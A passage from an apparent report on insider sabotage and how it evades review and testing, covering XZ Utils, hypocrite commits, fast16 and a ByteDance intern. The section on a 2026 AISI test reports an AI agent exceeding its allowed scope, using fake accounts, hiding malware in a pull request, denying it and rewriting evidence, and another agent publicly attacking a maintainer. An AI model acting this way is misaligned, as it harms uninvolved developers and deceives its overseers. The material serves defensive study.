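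Meanwhile the FBI knew that someone was passing secrets to Moscow, but it suspected the wrong man, a CIA counterintelligence officer named Brian Kelley. Investigators searched his home and found a hand-drawn map of a local park on which he had marked his jogging times. They thought it showed sites for secret exchanges. Kelley passed a polygraph test, but in August 1999 FBI agents accused him of espionage, and the CIA put him on leave for well over a year. He was cleared only after the FBI bought a file from a Russian source that included a recording of the spy's voice, which agents had expected to be Kelley's but recognized as Hanssen's.

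The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had "lost a measure of objectivity" and had not properly considered other possibilities. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General quotes this finding in its Montes review. Hanssen, the real spy, could see from the case system that the investigation was aimed at somebody in the CIA, and Band and colleagues report that this emboldened him.

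Kelley's case shows the danger of starting with a person and then looking for evidence. Once investigators thought he was guilty, they mistook his jogging map for a spy's map. Someone who searches a suspected engineer's history for sabotage will have the same problem, because almost any long-serving engineer has approved a bad change, disabled an inconvenient test or worked at odd hours.

### How spies compare with saboteurs

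Band and colleagues asked whether spies and saboteurs could be understood in the same way. The team included researchers from CERT, the Pentagon and private practice. They compared 30 of CERT's computer sabotage cases with nine espionage cases that involved computers, including those of Montes and Hanssen. They built one model of sabotage and one of espionage, using the same method as MERIT, and then looked for what the two had in common.

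| Finding | Sabotage (30 cases) | Espionage (9 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules | All cases with information (60% of the total) | All |
| Significant stress beforehand | All but one | 6 |
| Worrying behaviour before or during the crime | All but three | All |
| Technical warning signs that the employer missed | 27 of 28 | All cases with information |
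| Rule violations that the employer ignored or missed | 23 of 27 | All |
| Weak physical or electronic access controls | 28 | All cases with information |

In their introduction, Band and colleagues conclude that sabotage and espionage are "variations on the same aberrant behavior". The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Nine cases are very few, and the sponsor selected them. Like MERIT, the study has no comparison group, and its categories are very broad. For example, the table counts Montes among the spies who showed worrying behaviour, although her employer's periodic checks kept clearing her.

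Stress was less common among the spies than among the saboteurs, and Montes was one of the three spies who had no known stressful event behind their decision to spy. Most of the sabotage cases were single attacks, often through forgotten or secret accounts. The spies usually used less technical methods and generally relied on the access their jobs gave them, which they used repeatedly, although they often read things they had no need to know.

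A patient manipulator would want to corrupt something, as a saboteur does, but would work like a spy, using ordinary permissions, repeating small acts and protecting a good reputation. Neither group in the study represents such a person well.

One part of the comparison does apply to such a person. Punishing someone for breaking a rule may stop the behaviour, but it may also teach a determined insider to hide it better, as Montes did after her first security interview. Ignoring the violation is also dangerous, because an insider who gets away with something learns that the risk is low. This happened to Hanssen several times.

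### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), put similar findings into a model that insider-risk teams now use widely. They borrowed the idea of a critical path from project management, where it means the chain of steps that determines when a project will finish. In their version, the risk that an employee will commit a hostile act builds up through four kinds of factor:

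1. The person brings predispositions to the job. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists personality and psychiatric problems, previous violations and risky social connections.
2. Stressors then add pressure. They can be personal, professional or financial.
3. The person shows concerning behaviour that colleagues or supervisors could notice, such as security violations or serious conflicts.
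4. The organisation responds badly, for example by ignoring the behaviour or by punishing it in a way that deepens the grievance.

The order is not strict. A new stressor or a clumsy response from management can affect someone at any point, and circumstances such as good support can lower the risk.

Montes fits only part of this path. She had a risky social connection in the student who recruited her, she had made false statements, and the DIA repeatedly failed to pursue doubts about her. But she lacked the stressor, and her conduct at work looked more like dedication than trouble. The model describes people under growing strain better than someone who arrives with a settled purpose and is content in the job. The model is also not fully independent of the earlier comparison, since Shaw worked on both.

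The model's fourth factor, the employer's response, is the most useful because the employer can change it without predicting anyone's behaviour. The model has the same weakness as MERIT when used to pick out suspects. It might have helped in 1986 as a prompt to resolve complaints promptly and record who is responsible for following up a doubt, because three DIA offices discussed Montes that year and none took responsibility for the problem.

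### Sabotage that passes for inefficiency

Spies show how a person can stay hidden, but they mostly steal. The *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* is more helpful for understanding deliberate damage that looks like ordinary incompetence. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, issued it in January 1944 as a guide to encouraging sabotage by ordinary citizens in enemy and occupied countries, who had no training, special equipment or contact with an organised resistance.

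Some of the manual covers physical damage, such as blunting tools and contaminating fuel, but its better-known passages describe sabotage that needs no tools. People in meetings could refer every matter to a large committee, argue over the exact wording of minutes and reopen decisions settled at the last meeting. Managers could assign unimportant jobs first, multiply paperwork, and insist on perfection in products that hardly mattered while approving parts with hidden defects. Workers could do a job badly and blame the equipment, or avoid passing on their skills to newcomers.

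These suggestions relied on the fact that every workplace already has accidents, delays and poor decisions. The manual advised saboteurs to learn which failures were normal in their kind of work and then enlarge that "margin for error". It recommended acts for which many people could be responsible. It told anyone who might be blamed directly to act only rarely, have a plausible excuse and apologise profusely. It also suggested feigning stupidity, ignorance or excessive caution as cover.

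The manual is a set of instructions, so it shows what intelligence officers expected people to get away with, not how often they succeeded. Its logic is still sound and applies directly to software. A reviewer can delay an urgent security fix with objections about naming while approving a riskier change. An engineer can keep postponing the replacement of an unsafe component in favour of other necessary work. Neither has to write malicious code, and both could defend each decision in a meeting.

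Counting an engineer's mistakes is unlikely to show whether any were deliberate. Suppose engineers on a team normally make a serious error in 5 of every 100 changes, and one of them adds two deliberate errors, for a total of 7. Nearly a quarter of honest engineers with the same normal rate would make at least 7 errors in 100 changes by chance.

### Lessons for theft and lessons for manipulation

Several lessons from Montes and Hanssen are mainly about theft. Bag searches, limits on what each person may read and alerts for unusual downloads make it harder to take information out, but none of these measures would reveal a slanted report or a weakened program. The DIA's precautions do seem to have made theft harder, since Montes memorised secrets instead of carrying them out in her bag, and a person can memorise only so much.

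Hanssen's searches are a partial exception. An insider, whether a thief or a saboteur, may want to know if an investigation has started. Reviewing who looks up their own name or reads incident files unrelated to their work could therefore help in both cases. Keeping the investigation in a system that the suspect cannot read could also help.

How suspicions lapse also matters for both. Most odd events are innocent, and a single one rarely proves anything. But an organisation that records an unresolved doubt, with the evidence and a person responsible for following it up, can return to it when something new turns up. The record should describe what happened and not merely name a suspect, or the next investigator may repeat the FBI's mistake with Kelley.

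The most important lesson about manipulation is to check the work as well as the worker. Background investigations, polygraph tests and performance ratings all failed to expose Montes, and none of them could have shown whether her assessments were sound. To find that out, another analyst would have had to work from the original intelligence, reach a conclusion without relying on hers, and look for what she had left out. Such a check is useful even if nobody establishes the author's motive, because it also corrects honest errors. Engineers have an advantage over analysts assessing Cuba's intentions, because they can run a program and compare its behaviour with what its users need.

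## How do small malicious changes get past code review?

Code review is the main check on the work itself in most software projects. The reviewer mostly reads the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. A diff leaves out most of the rest of the program, and for files that aren't text it usually shows only that they changed. The reviewer will also probably spend less time on a change from a colleague with a good record than on one from a stranger. If the author describes the change's purpose honestly, review is faster because the reviewer can check the code against that purpose, but a dishonest description draws attention away from anything else the code does.

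### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools. Its library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux system, but one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for most of its history. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack on it from public emails and code in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). An account named Jia Tan sent its first patch to the project in October 2021, a small file of settings for text editors, and useful patches followed. Nobody has publicly established who ran the account, or whether it was one person.

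In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the XZ mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept patches. Another, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin replied in June that "longterm mental health issues" limited what he could do, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens replied that he was sorry about Collin's health but suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. The complainers' email addresses seem to appear nowhere else online, so investigators suspect that they worked with Jia Tan, though nobody has proved it.

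By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes to the project directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release. Jia Tan's patches had first earned lenient review and then turned a low-privilege contributor into an insider, without any break-in. From then on, much of what the account did needed no one's approval.

Other people did approve some of the preparatory changes. In November 2021 Jia Tan proposed an improved error message to libarchive, a separate project. The change also replaced a printing function that cleans text first with one that does not, and a maintainer accepted it. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen sent XZ code to speed up a calculation, which Collin edited and merged. This code used a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, and the backdoor later relied on that feature. Jia Tan then asked Google's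 OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with random input, to switch the feature off in its tests of XZ. Jia Tan gave a plausible technical reason, and OSS-Fuzz accepted the request.

The attack came in February 2024, in two parts. First, Jia Tan added compressed files containing hidden malicious code to the project's test data. Compression software needs odd and damaged files for its tests, and no reviewer can read such a file by eye. Second, the instructions for extracting the code were put only in the release package, the archive that Linux distributions download and build from, and not in the public repository.

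Release packages for software like XZ normally contain files that are not in the repository, because packaging tools generate them to make the program easier to build. Jia Tan altered one of these files. When a distribution built XZ as a standard package for a common type of processor, the altered file extracted the hidden code from the test data and put it into liblzma. A reviewer who read every change in the repository would have seen some new test files, but not the altered file. Comparing the package with the repository would have turned up extra files, as expected, so the reviewer would also have had to notice that one of them differed from its usual version.

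On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads liblzma indirectly. The backdoor intercepted part of the login check on those systems, so anyone with the attacker's private key could have run commands on them without an account.

Another change shows that a reviewer may have only one character to catch. Two days after the first compromised release, Jia Tan committed a change, described as a fix, to the build process's test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The test works by compiling a few lines of code. Jia Tan's version contained a stray full stop that prevented the code from compiling, so the build process treated Landlock as unavailable and left the protection out. The change affected only one of the project's two build systems. The full stop was visible in the public history, but Collin removed it only after the backdoor was discovered.

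Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while trying to reduce background activity on a test machine. He noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He traced the extra time to liblzma, and remembered that a memory-checking tool had reported odd errors there some weeks earlier. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the compromised versions had reached test and rolling editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

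Other people had seen those memory errors too. Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, later said he had worked with Jia Tan to fix them, not knowing that the backdoor caused them. Jia Tan had also spent weeks encouraging him to include the new version in Fedora. A good reputation affected how people interpreted evidence as well as how closely they read code.

### The experiment on Linux maintainers

XZ provides little evidence about how well reviewers do when they actually read a stranger's patch. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to find out in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021). They defined a hypocrite commit as a patch that fixes a real but minor bug while creating a more serious one.

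They focused on use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a flaw to take control of the machine. Some places in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already meet all but one of the conditions for the flaw. For example, a function might leak a small amount of memory by failing to release it when an operation goes wrong. Adding a line to release the memory looks like the obvious fix, but if another part of the kernel still uses that memory, the new line creates the flaw. The reviewer sees a sensible fix in the diff, and the code that makes it dangerous may be in a different file.

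In August 2020 the researchers emailed patches of this kind to kernel maintainers under false names. The paper describes three patches, each changing fewer than five lines. If a maintainer approved one, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw and supply a correct fix, so that no bad code entered the kernel.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported on its investigation in May 2021. It counted five patches from the false accounts and concluded that kernel developers had rejected or ignored all the invalid ones. They accepted one patch, which was correct because the researchers had failed to make it harmful. This result is much less alarming than the paper's title suggests. But a reviewer who ignores a patch has not necessarily noticed its flaw, and five patches are far too few to estimate a success rate.

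The board's wider audit is better evidence. Reviewers re-examined 435 kernel changes from people at the university, nearly all submitted openly and in good faith. They judged 349 correct, 39 in need of fixing, and 25 flawed but already repaired by later changes. At least 64 flawed changes, about one in seven, had therefore passed review. The university's rate may not be typical, since many of the patches came from research on automatic bug-finding. But if honest mistakes get through this often, deliberate imitations of them probably can too.

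Most of the public argument was about ethics. Critics objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, used up volunteers' time and abused the trust the project depends on. The dispute grew in April 2021, when another member of the group sent patches that maintainers considered worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said he would reject further contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones.

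Wu and Lu first replied that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, that they had collected no personal data, and that the university's ethics board had ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. They apologised for the time maintainers had lost. After the ban, they also withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. They said they had not asked permission because maintainers would then have watched for bad patches, and that not asking had been a mistake.

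The concern about forewarning reviewers is real, but it did not justify keeping the study secret from everyone. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails get approval from management first. The researchers could have asked one or two of the kernel's leaders for approval, and those leaders could have stopped any bad patch without telling the reviewers.

### An AI agent presses a maintainer

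In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Unlike in ordinary public use, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the model's 43 runs were affected.

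Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that, in the most serious run, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and looked for a project that the machine might download software from. It had very little evidence for its choice. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), one project's name matched a keyword in the exercise, and another developer's email domain matched an entry in the network's records. Neither developer was connected to the test.

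The agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. Its pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden code that would install malware, so the stated purpose was true but incomplete. The agent wrote the hidden code so that it would not run on the build server, where automated tests might have exposed it. The agent also lacked a reputation, so it tried to fake one. It used a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user.

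An outside developer ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and publicly warned that it was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), when a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. It went through three versions of the hidden code in all, and the maintainer refused the change.

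The false endorsement failed because anyone could check it by running the code, and someone had done so. Complaints about a slow maintainer, as in the XZ case, are much harder to disprove. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its staff learned of the attack on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

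### What the replays found

Anthropic and AISI both replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out what would have stopped the agent. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped without prompting in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers.

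In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI intervened just before the agent, Mythos 5, submitted the malicious change. During long tasks, the software around a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

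After an explicit section telling the model not to attack was added, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That is worrying, but the plain prohibition had far more effect than giving the model facts from which it could have worked out that it should stop. A maintainer who explains the harm to an agent in a comment thread is therefore unlikely to end an attack that has already started.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a guidance file for coding agents as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may encourage this kind of reasoning, but they had no access to the training data and their evidence is indirect.

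The behaviour also appeared in other runs and other models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and six other models did so in 0% to 8%. Newer Anthropic models had rates of 1% or less, but they also recognised more often than Mythos 5 that the scenario was a test of their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether better training or this recognition explained the lower rates. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

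### Trust gained through contribution

Mythos 5 approached the maintainers as a stranger, which gave them a reason to be careful. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions to a simulated project before malicious ones, which is closer to Jia Tan's method.

A history of good patches is reasonable evidence of skill but weaker evidence of good intentions, because an attacker has the same reason as an honest volunteer to do useful work at first. The history also becomes less informative as useful patches become easier to produce. Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ before adding the backdoor. Few attackers would spend that long, but an agent can write competent bug fixes for many projects at once.

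Maintainers who refuse a contribution can come under pressure to change their minds. Anthropic (2026) describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. Collin faced milder pressure from people who seemed to be impatient users, and he had no colleague to share the decision with.

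## How do small deliberate errors get past testing?

Testing can catch faults that reviewers miss, because it shows what a program does when it runs. But the tester has to know the correct result, which is easy for an invoicing program. For a physics simulation or the training of an AI model, often nobody knows the answer in advance, so engineers check whether a result looks plausible and whether a second run agrees with it. A saboteur can design an error that keeps results plausible and consistent across runs.

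### fast16 and the simulations it corrupted

The best-documented example is fast16, Windows malware from 2005. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026) gave the first public analysis. Although the malware was the work of a state and not an insider, its method is relevant to insider threats because it was designed to make certain calculations come out wrong, not to steal data or wreck machines.

Fast16's main component was a driver, a low-level program that loads when the computer starts, which sat between the disk and everything that read from it. When someone opened certain engineering programs, the driver replaced some of their instructions as they loaded into memory, leaving the copy on the disk unchanged. It used a table of 101 rules to find the code it was looking for. SentinelLABS ran these rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two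 or more of them. Those files were specialised tools for precise calculation in fields such as physics and civil engineering. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate things like car crashes and explosions.

fast16 altered results only under very narrow conditions. In LS-DYNA, the user had to have chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives, and the density of the simulated material had to reach 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Solid uranium normally has a density of 19, and Symantec's analysts say it can reach 30 only under the kind of shock that sets off a nuclear weapon. A car crash simulated on the same infected computer would have come out right. So would almost any test problem that an engineer might have used to check that the program was working.

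Above the threshold, fast16 lowered three stress values that represent the pressure in the uranium. The reduction grew with density, on a slope that would bring the values down to 1% of their true size at a density of 60. Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* (2026) describes the slope as linear, which would make the values about 3% too low at a density of 31 and about 10% too low at 33. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programmes, thinks the victims were reaching roughly those densities. The journalist Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, reports Albright's view that a drop of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual on the engineers' graphs.

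It is less clear what the engineers would have concluded. According to Zetter, the false figures made the pressure look too low, so a sound design would have seemed to fail. But when Symantec's analysts tested the tampering, the simulated core compressed more than it should have. Reversemode attributes this to the core having too little internal pressure to resist compression, which makes it "unphysically soft". Symantec leaves open whether the users saw a false failure, a false success or just inconsistent numbers. Any of these would have delayed them.

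### Why a second calculation would have agreed

An engineer who doubts a simulation can run it again on another computer. The fast16 malware copied itself to other machines on the same internal network, and SentinelLABS concludes that this made an independent calculation less likely to disagree with the corrupted one. Switching programs might not have helped either, because fast16's rules covered both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN.

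The simulation was also hard to compare with real measurements. Reversemode points out that published data on uranium become scarce at about the density where the tampering began, partly because governments classify them. The victims were still trying to find out how uranium behaves when compressed that much, which the attackers probably already knew.

The engineers may still have noticed that something was wrong. The rules fall into up to ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added the group for one older version after the group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that users saw odd results and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal, but the story is believable because people who get a strange result from a simulation usually suspect their own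 model first and the software vendor second, and few would have thought of sabotage in 2005.

A video that Israel's prime minister presented in 2018 may show a corrupted result. He described it as an Iranian simulation of a nuclear implosion. Reversemode measured the core in the video and estimated that it reached a density of about 47, or 2.5 times normal, which seems far beyond what an early weapons programme could achieve. One of the settings in fast16 uses the same figure. Reversemode admits to lacking the expertise to decide whether fast16 produced the video. If it did, a physicist who knew roughly what densities were possible could have rejected the result without a clean computer.

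### Who made fast16

The evidence about who made fast16 is circumstantial. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One tool included a list of drivers that the agency's operators might find on a hacked computer, so that they could avoid interfering with other governments' operations. The note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

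*Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) calls the software almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Zetter concludes more broadly that the United States, Israel or another ally likely made it. The likely target was Iran, where researchers were using both simulation programs at the time, although Albright does not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Nobody has publicly established whether the victims found the software. In October 2017, someone uploaded a sample to VirusTotal, which scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. When SentinelLABS published its analysis, only one of those products classed the file as malicious.

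### The ByteDance intern

A more recent case does involve an insider. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern named Tian Keyu of disrupting the training of AI models. ByteDance, Tian and third parties disagree so much about what he did that their claims have to be considered separately.

ByteDance confirmed on 19 October 2024 that an intern had interfered with model training in its commercial technology team and that it had dismissed him in August, according to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. In an internal notice in November, the company described the intern, Tian, as unhappy with how his team allocated resources and accused him of tampering with code to disrupt a research project, South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* reports. The notice dated the attacks to June and July 2024.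 ByteDance said official projects and other business were unaffected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company had some reason to play down the damage in public and to stress it in court.

Anonymous posts in October 2024 claimed that the attack involved more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures exaggerated but did not publish its own.

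Tian at first denied everything. Company insiders said he blamed another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. Two years later he admitted part of it on a podcast. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him as saying that he used a program written by GPT about five times in roughly ten days to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He said this intern had been shutting down colleagues' work and that a manager had failed to act on complaints. He rejected the word "poisoning" and denied that the interference lasted two months.

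Former colleagues answered with a long report, some of them under their own names. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) summarises their claims. They say the trouble began in March 2024, when a small image-generation project called LlamaGen kept failing. It recovered after its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the language model the project used to process text. The team later found that someone had altered the copy in a shared folder. A video-generation project, Goku, started in April and had similar problems. Its training runs went wrong without warning or quit, and the same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle looked for the cause until 30 July.

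The colleagues also say they found scripts that used administrator rights to replace files in PyTorch, a standard library for training models. The scripts then restored each file's original modification time and permissions. fast16 similarly copied the dates of genuine Windows files onto its own files.

These claims come from one side, and Tian had not publicly answered them in detail when Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) appeared in mid-October. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku work. They were therefore likely to be in a position to know what happened, but this does not confirm the technical details. Z Finance also argues that the claims contradict Tian's stated motive, because LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs at a time when no one was monopolising them, and sabotaged runs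 waste computing time without freeing it for anyone else. The argument is good if the colleagues' dates are right, but it depends entirely on their report.

### What the court decided

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

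The ruling does not settle the technical dispute, because either ten days of stopping someone's jobs or five months of hidden tampering could be a breach of contract. In August, IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported on a separate case, Beijing's first criminal conviction for damaging an AI model. An engineer surnamed Wang received five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan, less than half of what the civil court ordered Tian to pay.

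If the colleagues are right about the method, it explains why the fault was so hard to find. Rerunning the training code would have loaded the same altered file again, and comparing the project's code with last week's version would have shown no difference, because the fault was in a library that the code used. Large training runs also fail fairly often for innocent reasons, such as a faulty chip, so occasional failures look like bad luck.

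### How many runs it takes to notice a small drop

How well an occasional failure can hide among innocent ones is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of a team's training runs normally finish without trouble, and that someone introduces a fault that lowers this to 79%. The team compares the old version of the code with the new one. It will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a significance level of 5%), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (a power of 80%). A standard formula gives the number of runs, n, that it needs for each version:

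n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 79%, the bracketed term is 0.16 + 0.1659 = 0.3259 and the divisor is 0.01², or 0.0001, which gives about 25,600 runs of each version. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the bracketed term is 0.37 and the divisor is 0.01, so 290 runs of each are enough. Detecting a drop one-tenth the size takes almost 90 times as many runs, mainly because the formula squares the difference.

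No team will train a large model 25,600 times to check one change. With 500 runs of each version, a team would detect the one-point drop only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore almost no evidence against a small deliberate fault unless the team also reports how small a difference it could have detected.

The formula applies to results that vary by chance. Many ordinary programs always give the same output for the same input, so a single failed test is enough to show that something has changed. Even in training, a team can check more than whether a run finished. For example, it can compare intermediate values from two runs that start from identical settings, although small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations may prevent an exact match.

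Detection also depends on whether the extra failures are spread evenly. A one-point drop could mean that every kind of task fails slightly more often, or that one kind, making up 1.25% of all tasks, has gone from succeeding 80% of the time to never succeeding. Ten trials of that kind on each version would almost certainly reveal the second fault, but the tester has to know which kind to try. The attacker has an advantage because the attacker chose it.

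fast16 is an extreme example of a concentrated fault. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of setting it off even once. Somebody must then notice that the result is wrong, and with fast16 the error just above the threshold was only a few percent. Testers do better when they deliberately choose extreme or unusual inputs, and better still when they concentrate on the cases where a wrong answer would do the most harm. For a weapons designer those were the simulations above a density of 30.

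### Two checks with the same blind spot

The usual response to an unreliable check is to add a second one. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If the checks are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, so 10 of every 1,000 faults get through. But if both have the same blind spot, the second misses exactly the same faults as the first, and 100 get through. The second check then adds work and makes people more confident without catching any more faults.

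Most real pairs of checks fall between these extremes. The combined miss rate depends on how often the second check misses faults that the first has already missed. If it misses half of them, the combined rate is 5%, which is much better than 10% but five times the 1% that the team would expect from multiplying the two rates.

On a network infected with fast16, repeating a calculation on a second computer would have caught an engineer's typing mistake or a faulty processor, so the check may well have had a good record, but it would have reproduced the tampering exactly. In the colleagues' account of ByteDance, every rerun that used the shared folder had the same weakness, while downloading the model again from its original source did not. Two AI agents built on the same model may tend to overlook the same things, as may two human reviewers who read only the diff. Recomputing a result is most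 useful when the second calculation shares as little as possible with the first, including libraries and stored files.

Even the 1% figure is too optimistic for deliberate faults. It is an average over all faults, and teams usually estimate such averages from honest mistakes, which aren't designed to evade the checks. An insider who can run both checks before submitting a change can keep adjusting the fault until it passes them. It therefore helps to have at least one check that the author of the change cannot run or see in advance.

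### Can AI models find planted faults?

AI models are beginning to help with this kind of detection. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found the fast16 sample in 2019 but could not work out what it did. Zetter reports that he and the researcher Vitaly Kamluk made progress years later, when they used AI to analyse it. SentinelOne then turned the investigation into an eight-stage test for AI models, in which new evidence repeatedly overturns earlier conclusions. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of the six model families completed the test, and that both made real errors.

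Searching for a fault in software that may be clean is harder than examining a file that someone already suspects. Quesma's *Introducing BinaryAudit* describes a test in which AI agents without access to the source code looked for backdoors that researchers had planted in compiled programs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors in small and medium-sized programs 49% of the time. Most of the models also flagged many clean programs. Newer models may do considerably better, but false alarms would matter even with a higher detection rate, because nearly all the programs a company checks are clean.

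Both tests use compiled programs, and the results may not apply to machine-learning code. A hidden way past a login check has no innocent purpose, so any that an agent finds is worth reporting. But training code is full of choices that are merely doubtful, such as an odd learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or a filter that removes too much data. An agent looking for sabotage there would mostly find honest mistakes.

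## What changes when an AI agent acts on text that many people can edit?

A saboteur who wants to change a program usually has to get code past a reviewer, or at least into a folder that the program loads. AI agents open another route because they read wikis, tickets and setup notes before they act, and most organisations let far more people edit those than production code. A false line on a wiki page used to do harm only if a person read it, believed it and acted on it. Now an agent can act on the line within minutes, using the access of someone who never saw it.

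### From an edit to an action

A company might keep its release instructions in a runbook, a wiki page that lists the steps and settings for operating a system. Several hundred employees can edit the page, which is how it stays up to date. When one of them changes a line, the wiki records the edit under that person's name, but nobody has to approve it.

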